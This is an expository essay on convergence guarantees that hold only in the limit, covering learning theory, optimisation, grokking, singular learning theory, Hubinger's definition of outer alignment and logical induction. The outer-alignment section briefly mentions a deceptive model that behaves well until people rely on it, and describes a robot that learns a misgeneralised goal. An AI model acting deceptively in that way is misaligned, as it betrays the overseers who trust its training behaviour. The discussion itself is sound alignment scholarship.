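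The no-free-lunch theorem for learning rests on the same argument. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, if the dataset is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, then for every rule there is a noiseless problem on which the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the dataset. The name comes from the averaging step, which shows that every rule has an average error of exactly one half on unseen points over all possible labellings. On average, then, a neural network does no better on those points than random guessing.

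That average gives equal weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings are patternless. Real tasks have patterns, which is why learning works, so the theorem doesn't predict failure on any actual task. But a guarantee does need an assumption about the task, and mild assumptions are not enough. Devroye and colleagues give exercises that extend these results to cases where $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is infinitely differentiable, or where the points with label 1 form a convex shape in the plane. A smooth function can still go up and down a million times, and a convex shape can include any subset of a million points on a circle and leave out the rest.

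### Errors that fall as slowly as one likes

The hard labelling above changes with $n$, but Devroye's paper shows that no rule has a guaranteed rate of convergence even when the distribution is fixed. For any rule and any sequence $a_n$ that tends to zero, however slowly, there is one distribution on which the rule's error exceeds $L^*+a_n$ for infinitely many $n$. Thomas Cover had proved this in 1968 for sequences such as $n^{-0.01}$. The 1996 book proves that the error can exceed $L^*+a_n$ for every $n$ if the sequence is decreasing and starts at 1/16 or below. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) distinguish these results, where a single distribution is bad for the whole sequence, from bounds whose worst distribution varies with $n$.

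The construction again uses random labels, but with infinitely many points of unequal probability. The probabilities decrease so slowly that the points after the $n$-th have total probability at least $8a_n$. A dataset of $n$ examples contains at most $n$ different points, so the points it misses also have total probability at least $8a_n$, and a rule gets about half of this wrong. The proof shows that, with probability at least 84%, the error stays above $2a_n$ for every $n$ at once. Some labelling must therefore keep the expected error above $a_n$ for every $n$.

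For example, let $a_n = 1/(16(1+\log_{10}n))$. On the corresponding distribution, the rule's expected error stays at or above 1% until about 178,000 examples, 0.5% until 316 billion, and 0.25% until $10^{24}$. If the rule is universally consistent, its expected error still converges to zero.

### Guarantees from a restricted class

Devroye and colleagues conclude that the Bayes error is too hard a target. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had developed a more modest target in the 1970s, the lowest error within a class of classifiers chosen in advance. The important property of this class is its flexibility.

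A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. Its VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Lines cannot shatter any other set of four points either, so linear classifiers in the plane have $V=3$. With $d$ measurements, they have $V=d+1$. Convex polygons have infinite $V$ because a polygon can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle.

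If $V$ is finite, the class produces at most $(n+1)^V$ different labellings of $n$ points. Linear classifiers with ten measurements have $V=11$, so on 1,000 points they produce at most about $10^{33}$ of the $10^{301}$ possible labellings. Classifiers that agree on all the points count as one, so adding up failure probabilities, which required a finite class, also works for infinite classes with finite $V$.

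Suppose that some classifier in the class is perfect, and that training returns one with no errors on the examples. For every distribution of this type, the true error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\max\left(\frac{8V}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon},\;\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta\right).$$

For ten measurements, an error of 5% and 95% confidence, the first term is $1{,}760\times8.02$ and the second is 426, so 14,120 examples are enough. If the class may contain no perfect classifier, a similar formula in the book requires about 31.4 million examples and guarantees only an error within five percentage points of that of the best classifier in the class.

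These figures are too pessimistic, and other results in the book indicate by how much. When a perfect classifier exists in the class, there is a method whose expected error is at most $2V/n$, so 440 examples bring it to 5%. In the other direction, every rule has an expected error of at least

$$\frac{V-1}{2en}\left(1-\frac1n\right)$$

on some distribution of this type, so 35 examples are too few for any rule to guarantee 5%. A bound with a better rate isn't always better in practice, though. In 1984 Kenneth Alexander proved an inequality that removes a logarithmic factor from the expected gap between training error and true error. But it is weaker than an earlier inequality until $n$ exceeds $2^{6144}$, a number with 1,850 digits.

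A finite VC dimension is also necessary. If $V$ is infinite, then for every rule and every $n$ there is a distribution for which the class contains classifiers with errors arbitrarily close to zero, but the rule's expected error is at least about 18%. Large neural networks have finite VC dimensions, but they are so high that bounds of this kind are usually vacuous.

### Three universal rates

VC bounds cover the worst distribution at each $n$. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that this is too pessimistic, because in practice the source of the data stays the same while the developer collects more of it. They study how fast the error falls on each distribution separately. In their definition, a class is learnable at rate $R$ if

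$$\exists\hat h\;\;\forall P\;\;\exists C,c>0\;\;\forall n:\quad \mathbf E\left[\mathrm{er}(\hat h_n)\right]\le C\,R(cn),$$

where $\hat h$ is the rule, $\mathrm{er}(\hat h_n)$ is the true error of the classifier it returns after $n$ examples, and $P$ ranges over the distributions for which the class contains classifiers with errors arbitrarily close to zero. The constants $C$ and $c$ may depend on $P$.

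Bousquet and colleagues proved that every nontrivial class falls into one of three cases: its best possible rate is exponential, $e^{-n}$, or linear, $1/n$, or it requires arbitrarily slow rates. Finite classes have an exponential rate because, if $\varepsilon$ is the smallest positive error of any classifier in a finite class $H$, the probability that some classifier in $H$ with positive error fits all $n$ examples is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Thresholds on a line, which answer 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it, have a linear rate. The class of all classifiers requires arbitrarily slow rates, in line with Devroye's theorem. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three cases to any fixed number of labels.

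Whether the rate is exponential depends on a guessing game. An adversary names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary may declare the prediction wrong as long as some classifier in the class still fits all the labels so far. If the adversary cannot continue the game forever, the rate is exponential. With thresholds, the adversary can continue forever by always naming a point between the highest point labeled 0 and the lowest point labeled 1.

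A classifier's expected error can fall exponentially on every distribution while its worst-case error falls only as $1/n$. Suppose two classifiers differ only on one rare input, which has probability $q$. Until that input appears in the data, a rule has to guess its label, so the expected error after $n$ examples, averaged over the two possible labels, is $\tfrac q2(1-q)^n$. This falls exponentially in $n$ for each fixed $q$, but at each $n$ the worst $q$ is $1/(n+1)$, where the error is about $1/(2en)$.

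In that example the worst case still shrinks. In others it doesn't, and Bousquet and colleagues note that a class can have an exponential rate while its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the inputs come in separate blocks, with $K$ points in block $K$, and each classifier in the class answers 1 on some points of a single block and 0 everywhere else. Consider the rule that answers 1 only on points it has seen with label 1. It can err only on the finitely many points whose true label is 1, and its expected error falls exponentially on every distribution. If the points of block $K$ are equally likely and half of them have label 1, the expected error is

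$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)^n\approx\tfrac12e^{-n/K}.$$

With ten million examples, this is 0.002% if $K$ is a million and 49.5% if $K$ is a billion. Knowing only that the rate is exponential isn't enough to tell which figure applies. An exponential rate also allows a switch like the one in Geyer's estimator, since a larger $C$ can account for any errors before the switch.

Bousquet and colleagues are right that a developer who trains on more and more data from one source observes the learning curve for a single distribution. Their theorem helps to explain why such curves can fall much faster than VC theory suggests, but it doesn't show where on the curve a given run lies.

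### Neural networks

Early consistency proofs for neural networks, from the 1990s, showed that suitable networks exist but gave no feasible way to find them. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) proved consistency for infinitely wide and infinitely deep networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing training error in small steps.

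With suitable random starting weights, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to using a kernel method, which predicts from a combination of the training labels, weighted using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called the Neural Tangent Kernel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues then let the number of layers go to infinity. The resulting classifier depends on the activation function $\phi$, which each unit applies to its input. Let $z$ be a standard normal variable, and let $A$ and $A'$ be the means of $\phi(z)$ and of its derivative $\phi'(z)$.

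| Activation function | Classifier in the limit of infinite depth |
|---|---|
| $A=0$, $A'=0$ | Copies the label of the nearest example |
| $A\ne0$ (all cases analysed so far) | Gives every input the most common label in the dataset |
| $A=0$, $A'\neq0$ | Weights each example by roughly $1/\text{distance}^{\alpha}$ |

Only the distance-weighted vote can be consistent, and the theorem guarantees this when $\alpha$ equals the dimension $d$ of the data. The exponent is

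$$\alpha=-\frac{2\log (A')^2}{\log B'},$$

where $B'$ is the mean of $\phi'(z)^2$. For two-dimensional data, Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose $\phi(x)=(x^3+(\sqrt6-3)x)/\sqrt{12}$. This gives $(A')^2=\tfrac12$ and $B'=2$, so $\alpha=2$, as required. Data of another dimension need a different activation function.

The proof also assumes that the inputs lie on part of a sphere and that the predictions are an average over infinitely many networks. It relies on the order of the limits too, taking width and depth to infinity before the number of examples grows. A real network has finite width and depth, and a developer trains it once on a fixed dataset.

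Another result in the same paper shows why such limits should not be read as descriptions of real networks. The most popular activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has $A\approx0.4$. In the limit, a ReLU network ignores its input and always gives the most common label. Real ReLU networks of moderate depth do not do this, although experiments have found that extreme depth can harm them. If this negative result is a poor guide to a network with 50 layers, the positive result also needs a separate check before it is applied to one.

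Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether finite networks can be consistent in this way and how many examples infinite ones need. They cite a logarithmic rate of convergence for distance-weighted classifiers and conclude that many examples would be necessary. If the excess error falls like $1/\log n$, halving it requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a million to a trillion.

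Later work gives faster rates, but not for all distributions. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) derives the best possible rates for restricted classes of functions. Some restriction is unavoidable because Devroye's theorem applies to every classification rule, including neural networks. To use such a rate, a developer would have to know that the task belongs to the restricted class. Devroye and colleagues point out that data alone can't establish this, because one can't tell from a finite sample whether $\eta$ is, for example, twice differentiable.

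## Training algorithms that converge too slowly to matter

The classifier theorems let the number of examples grow. Many optimisation theorems instead let the number of training steps grow, and show that training eventually reaches a good solution without bounding how many steps that takes.

### Saddle points

Gradient descent moves a model's parameters in the direction in which the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, falls fastest. It can stall at a saddle point, where the loss surface is level but falls in some directions and rises in others, like the top of a mountain pass. A saddle is strict if the surface curves downwards in at least one direction. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle if the loss is twice continuously differentiable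 and the step size is below $1/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change.

One of their examples is

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14y^4-\tfrac12y^2,$$

which has a saddle at the origin and minima at $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A step of size $\alpha$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\alpha$ and, near the saddle, multiplies $y$ by about $1+\alpha$. Gradient descent therefore ends at the saddle only if $y$ starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero. But with $\alpha=0.1$, it takes 121 steps for $y$ to grow from one millionth to 0.1, and 2,392 steps if it starts at $10^{-100}$. The theorem treats both starts alike.

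A random start that close to zero is extremely unlikely. However, in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) built smooth functions on which gradient descent itself leads that close to zero. These functions have a series of saddles, and training has to leave each one along a different coordinate. While the first coordinate grows, the loss curves upwards in all the later ones, so gradient descent shrinks them towards zero. The second coordinate is therefore already tiny when training reaches the second saddle, where it has to grow.

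Suppose every coordinate starts at 0.1. At each step, the growing coordinate increases by 50% and the later ones halve, and training leaves a saddle when the growing coordinate reaches 1. Escaping the first saddle takes 6 steps, the second 16, the third 44, the fourth 119 and the tenth about 47,000. In the construction Du and colleagues use for their proof, each further saddle multiplies the time by at least 3.7. Gradient descent takes more than 135,000 steps to reach a minimum with ten coordinates, and more than $10^{56}$ with a hundred. In their simulations with five and ten coordinates, the plateaus lengthened at the predicted rate.

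Perturbed gradient descent, which Chi Jin and colleagues analysed in 2017, avoids this problem by adding a small random push when the slope is nearly zero and there has been no recent push. If the push leaves the next coordinate at 0.01, that coordinate needs only 12 steps to reach 1, no matter how many saddles came before. Their bound on the number of steps depends on the number of parameters only through a logarithm. But the bound contains an unspecified constant, and the user would have to know smoothness properties of the loss to choose the right settings.

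Ordinary training is already noisy, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. But Du and colleagues expect SGD to need exponential time in the worst case unless its noise has a component in every direction, and Lee and colleagues point out that noise from sampling examples often doesn't. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) shows that the difficulty doesn't require many parameters, by giving a function of two variables with an exponential escape time.

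These are worst cases, and they don't show that any real network gets stuck. Du and colleagues mention a matrix problem on which gradient descent, given a reasonable random start, stays away from all saddles. But their worst-case result means that the 2016 theorem can't be used to estimate how long a run will take. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, a 2018 survey, states that theorem and then cautions that "almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence". Lee and colleagues do prove a rate for many functions, with an error of at most $Cb^k$ after $k$ steps, where $b<1$, but $C$ can be large enough to allow for any number of steps spent near saddles.

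### Q-learning with a shrinking step size

Saddles in the loss surface delay training, but Q-learning can be just as slow on a problem that has no loss surface. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method, which means it learns from rewards. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each state (situation), using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the true values with probability one. Their main conditions are that the system tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the step sizes $\alpha_t$ have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite one.

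Take a world with one state, one action and no reward, so that the true value is zero. The update is

$$Q_{t+1}=Q_t+\alpha_t(0+\gamma Q_t-Q_t).$$

Start the estimate at 1 and let $\alpha_t=1/t$, which meets the conditions. Each update multiplies the estimate by $1-(1-\gamma)/t$, so the error after $t$ steps is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{k}\right)\approx t^{-(1-\gamma)}.$$

The approximation holds because the logarithm of the product is roughly $-(1-\gamma)(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1t)$, and the sum in brackets grows like $\ln t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, the error is about $t^{-0.01}$, which is still 0.87 after a million steps and 0.76 after a trillion. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about $100^{100}=10^{200}$ steps.

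Q-learning can be slow with the natural step size of $1/t$, which makes the estimate a plain average of everything observed so far. Q-learning computes the targets it averages from its own earlier estimates, and a plain average never discounts the bad early ones. Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved in 2003 that the time required can grow exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$ with this step size, but grows only polynomially with $1/t^\omega$ for $\omega$ between one half and one. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) proves a polynomial bound for the step size $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$. With that step size, the error in the one-state example is exactly $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$, because the product telescopes.

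| Step size, with $\gamma=0.99$ | Steps until the error is 0.01 |
|---|---|
| $1/t$ | about $10^{200}$ |
| $1/t^{0.6}$ | about 465,000 |
| $1/(1+0.01t)$ | 9,900 |
| 0.1 throughout | 4,603 |

All of these except the constant step size satisfy the conditions of the 1992 theorem, so we can't use the theorem to distinguish a run of 9,900 steps from one of $10^{200}$. The constant step size violates those conditions and is the fastest.

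The constant step size does better only because this example has no noise. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) analyses a small problem with random transitions, where a constant step size $\eta$ leaves a variance of at least $\eta/(96(1-\gamma)^2)$ once the run is long enough. For $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate of a true value of 75 has a standard deviation of at least 3.2, which more steps don't remove. Shrinking step sizes average the noise away, but their error bounds can also be large. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) gives a bound for an averaged form of Q-learning whose fastest-vanishing term is proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)^6T)$ after $T$ steps, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ is a trillion. The choice of step size is still "often ignored" in the theory, according to *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with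 LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026), which analyses a schedule that the user sets for a run length fixed in advance.

### Grokking

Neural networks can also look as if they have finished learning long before they have. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables. One table contained division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with only 97 numbers, and the network was trained on half of the entries. Its accuracy on that half was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only at about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

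The delay was typical of datasets barely large enough for the network to generalise. One table listed how permutations of five objects combine. When 25 to 30% of its entries were in the training data, removing a further 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With larger datasets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On the polynomial $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. Such an experiment can't determine whether a longer run would have succeeded.

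Researchers have since explained the delay in some small settings. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained a simpler network on the permutation table with twenty random seeds. Every run memorised its training data by step 390, but reached 95% test accuracy only between steps 27,600 and 160,500, with a median of 64,050. The network represents each of the 120 permutations by a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated from the table alone a 16-dimensional subspace in which these representations can support the exact solution. Confining the representations to this subspace from the start cut the median to 150 steps, and rotating them partway towards it at step 5,000 of an ordinary run shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2. This is good evidence that the search for the subspace causes the delay, since rotating the starting point towards a random subspace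 of the same size had no effect.

They also fitted a formula for the delay, using runs that started closer to the subspace than usual. It predicted the median delay of ordinary runs with an error of 1.4%. But ordinary runs all start at about the same distance from the subspace, so the formula predicts nearly the same delay for each, although the slowest took almost six times as long as the fastest. The subspace is also undefined for tasks without this algebraic structure. And the long plateau depends on the optimiser. With small batches, the same network memorised and generalised at almost the same time.

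Some networks never generalise, however long they train. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model simple enough to solve. Each input has one informative feature, with strength $\varepsilon$, and $d$ irrelevant ones that the model can use to memorise. Memorising is quick, but learning the informative feature takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If there are more irrelevant features than examples, test accuracy ends at chance. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters towards zero, can also prevent generalisation. With 400 examples, 360 irrelevant features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formulas predict that a weight decay of 0.001 keeps test accuracy below 95% forever, and the simulations match this prediction. High training accuracy and low test accuracy alone therefore don't show whether more steps would help.

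Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, give weight decay the opposite role. In their account, the memorising solution has larger parameters than the generalising one, and the delay is the time that weight decay takes to shrink them:

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}=\Theta\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}\right).$$

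Here $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is the rate of shrinkage, the fraction compares the squared sizes of the two solutions, and $\Theta$ hides constant factors. A practical version of the law, applied at the moment of memorisation, predicted the delay with an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. The law can't be general, because under it the delay would grow without limit as weight decay goes to zero, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and Gning and Dohmatob prove that grokking can happen without it.

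Predicting individual runs is possible when the training recipe stays the same. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used 466 grokking runs to build a forecaster that gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the grokking delay. The forecaster failed when Howe changed the training recipe in ways that broke the usual link between parameter size and generalisation. Howe then trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds, and tracked when each learned to continue a sequence from earlier in its text. A component that attends to the previous word formed a median of 975 steps before the models learned this skill, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned it. In an artificial language where this component is useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning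 the skill. Combining it with a measure of the models' behaviour removed the false alarms.

Warnings of delayed generalisation, or grokking, have to be recalibrated when training settings change, because the timescale depends heavily on them. On a task of translating simple commands into actions, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found that reducing the learning rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ moved generalisation from about step 1,700 to about step 115,000. A change in the geometry of the loss came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. Whether a delay appears at all can depend on model size, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) looks for the smallest size at which all ten seeds show the delay.

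### Singular learning theory

A network that groks seems to move from a solution that memorises to one that generalises. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, has a formula for such switches, but the formula describes Bayesian learning as the amount of data grows. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior and shifts probability towards settings that fit the data, which gives the posterior.

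For a region $W$ of parameters around a good solution $w^*$, the free energy $F_n(W)$ is the negative logarithm of the region's weight in the posterior before normalisation, so a lower free energy means more probability. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives its leading terms as

$$F_n(W)=-\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n+O_P(\log\log n),$$

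where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\varphi$ is the prior. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the learner must specify the parameters to keep the loss low. In classical models it is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is often smaller, because many changes to the parameters leave the network's output unchanged. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ eventually gets nearly all the probability.

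"Eventually" can again mean a very long time, because the last term also contains constants. Suppose the coefficients of two equally good regions differ by 1, and the region with the larger coefficient is twice as wide in 721 directions. The extra width lowers that region's free energy by $721\ln2\approx500$, so the other region catches up only when $\log n=500$, at about $10^{217}$ examples.

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), AI safety researcher Joar Skalse objects to the use of this limit. He argues that classical results such as VC bounds already explain good generalisation from infinite data, and that the puzzle is why networks generalise from little data when they could fit the same data with many functions that generalise badly. That depends on the prior and on which parameters produce which functions, and he says singular learning theory abstracts away from both.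 In his example, a learner fits polynomials of degree four, where the coefficient of $x^4$ is a product of five parameters and lower coefficients are products of fewer. He says $\lambda$ is smaller at $x^4$ than at simpler polynomials that fit the same data point, so the learner is biased towards the more complicated answer.

Skalse rejects a more common objection, that people train networks by gradient descent and not by Bayesian updating, because he considers the two similar enough in practice. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that he probably sees a bigger gap there than Skalse does. Murfet agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and wrote that he had met people who believed it did. He answered the objection about the infinite-data limit by saying that the accuracy of the asymptotic formula is an empirical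 question. He said the formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in a small model, but left open whether it would for large language models.

Later work has narrowed but not closed the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer solutions with many redundant directions, but proves that a version with added noise is pulled towards them. The proof doesn't cover networks with non-analytic activation functions, such as ReLU. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD training.

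*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives the learning coefficient $\lambda$ for two ways a small network can learn, and describes how the posterior can switch abruptly from one region of parameter space to another at a critical number of examples. A grokking experiment fixes the number of examples and increases the number of training steps, so its switch occurs in a different limit from the one in the formula.

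Researchers can nevertheless estimate $\lambda$ for one trained network. They let the parameters wander randomly while pulling them back towards their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats each point in training this way, as the centre of its own local Bayesian model. The estimate sometimes jumps during training, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) links these jumps to the formation of new internal structure. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), changes in $\lambda$ correspond to qualitative changes in a model's behaviour. These observations come from finite runs and don't depend on a limit, but treating the estimate as the formula's $\lambda$ assumes that $n$ is large enough for the formula to hold.

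In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the limit theorem of singular learning theory is true, but argues that guaranteeing its predictions may take a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He also reports that estimates of the learning coefficient $\lambda$ don't level off as the theory predicts, even approximately. He attributes this partly to the theory's requirement of a clean separation between directions that matter and directions that don't. In trained networks, the strengths of the directions in a weight matrix tend to fall off gradually without reaching zero. Vaintrob still values the measurements, and compares the coefficient to heat capacity in physics, which people can measure and use whether or not a particular theory of it applies.

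## Outer alignment and logical induction, two standards defined in the limit

The limits discussed so far appear in theorems about learning methods. Alignment researchers also use limits to define a good training objective or good reasoning about mathematics.

### What the infinite data are for

Developers train a model by lowering a loss or raising a reward, either of which is an objective that scores the model's behaviour. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained two ways this can go wrong. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the objective to what people want. Inner alignment concerns the goal the trained model follows, which may differ from the objective.

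In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) gave outer alignment a definition that refers to a limit. An objective $r$ is outer aligned if, with perfect training and infinite data,

$$\forall M:\quad M\text{ is optimal for }r\;\Rightarrow\;M\text{ is intent aligned}.$$

A model is intent aligned if pursuing its apparent goal as well as possible would involve no action that people would judge bad or dangerous. The apparent goal is the one that an ideal method of inferring goals from behaviour would attribute to the model.

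The idealisation removes every fault that better training could fix, so any fault that remains lies in the objective. Hubinger's example is a model trained to maximise paperclips, which is a bad objective however much data there is. If a developer rewards a delivery robot for bringing parcels to the right person, and in every training building that person sits in the room nearest the entrance, the robot may learn to go to the nearest room. It would then do perfectly in training and fail in a building where the person sits elsewhere. Data from every building would rule this robot out, so the objective is not to blame. Hubinger puts deception in the same category. A model that behaves well only until people rely on it must act against the objective at some point, which a model that is optimal on all data never does.

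Hubinger adds two conditions on the trained model. Objective robustness means the model's apparent goal fits the training objective. Capability robustness means the model pursues its goal competently even in situations unlike those in training. Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment. If the model also has capability robustness, it takes no bad actions. A proof that the parcel objective is outer aligned would not establish either condition for the robot produced by one training run. The same gap remains for debate, a training method that some researchers propose as a route to outer alignment.

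### Infinite data from which source?

Readers of the post asked which distribution the infinite data come from. The distribution matters because even unlimited data from one set of buildings may not show how other buildings are laid out. Hubinger answered in a footnote that the model must have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, and that in reinforcement learning it must follow the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences. Both requirements apply in deployment as well as training.

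Including both sources doesn't settle how much weight each one gets. A defender of the definition argued that in supervised learning, where every example has a label, the proportions don't matter, because perfect loss requires the right answer on every example, however rare. A critic replied that this is true only if identical inputs always have identical labels. Real datasets almost never contain the same MRI scan twice, but infinite data would, and two patients with the same scan can differ in whether they have cancer. The model then has to choose the more common label, and that can depend on where the data come from.

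Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training hospitals, and 80% in the hospitals that later use the model. If a share $w$ of the examples with this scan comes from deployment, the overall share with cancer is

$$0.3(1-w)+0.8w=0.3+0.5w.$$

A model that minimises its error rate answers "cancer" when this exceeds one half, which happens when $w$ is above 0.4.

| Share of examples from deployment | Share with cancer | Optimal answer | Error rate in deployment |
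|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | No cancer | 80% |
| 25% | 42.5% | No cancer | 80% |
| 50% | 55% | Cancer | 20% |
| 98% | 79% | Cancer | 20% |

Each answer is optimal for infinite data in the stated proportions. Even with infinitely many deployment examples, "no cancer" is optimal if their share goes to zero, as it does when they make up $\sqrt n$ of the first $n$ examples. The conflict disappears if the input also names the hospital, since the model can then give different answers at different hospitals.

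Hubinger's footnote fixes the proportions, because a model encounters a definite number of each kind of input. But the optimal answer then depends on how long the hospitals use the model, which is odd for a property of an objective. If training included a million of these scans, "no cancer" stays optimal until the hospitals have sent about 667,000 more. The critic's broader complaint was that such a definition counts some failures of generalisation as faults of the objective, though it was meant to separate the two.

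Memorisation causes a different problem, because a model only ever encounters finitely many inputs, and a lookup table with the best answer to each of them has perfect loss. One reader suggested that Hubinger must mean every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger rejected this reading because it was stronger than he needed and, since it relies on a counterfactual, harder to define. Another reader pointed out that, under the original reading, no objective can be outer aligned if such a table is not intent aligned, because every objective has such a table among its optimal models.

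If the objective is good, the table does no harm on the inputs it receives. But intent alignment depends on the model's goal, and a million memorised answers fit many goals that call for different answers to the next input. The definition therefore seems to need a set of possible inputs after all. Hubinger makes a related concession that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

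Some readers doubted the categories. One asked for mathematical notation and a toy model, and noted that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, an agent can't do very well outside its training distribution unless something restricts what it meets there. According to a comment drafted for the *Alignment Newsletter*, performance should improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between objective robustness and capability robustness. Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), objects to writing a near-perfect objective and then getting a model to care only about that. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his essay as arguing that each step contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

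These objections count against treating outer alignment as a precise specification. The definition still works for sorting failures, since it distinguishes the paperclip objective from the parcel robot without requiring a rate of convergence.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction is a more exact standard, and it is supported by theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how to reason well about mathematical claims one hasn't yet had time to settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires certainty about everything that follows from what one is already certain of. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

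"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. Traders are programs that place buy and sell orders based on the price history. A trader's computing time for day $n$ may grow only polynomially in $n$, and its orders must change continuously with the prices. Without continuity, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents could have no stable price.

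Let $V_n(W)$ be the net value of a trader's cash and shares on day $n$ if $W$ is the correct assignment of truth values, where $W$ ranges over the assignments that the proven statements have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if

$$\inf_{n,W}V_n(W)>-\infty\quad\text{and}\quad\sup_{n,W}V_n(W)=\infty,$$

so that its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share daily, and a proof arrives on day 100. By then the trader has risked 50 dollars. From then on every share is worth a dollar, and each further day adds 50 cents of certain profit.

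A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it. Informally, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) puts it, no efficient trader can reliably make money.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one condition, including that the price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below $p-\varepsilon$ and rose above $p+\varepsilon$ infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and earn at least $2\varepsilon$ each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1.

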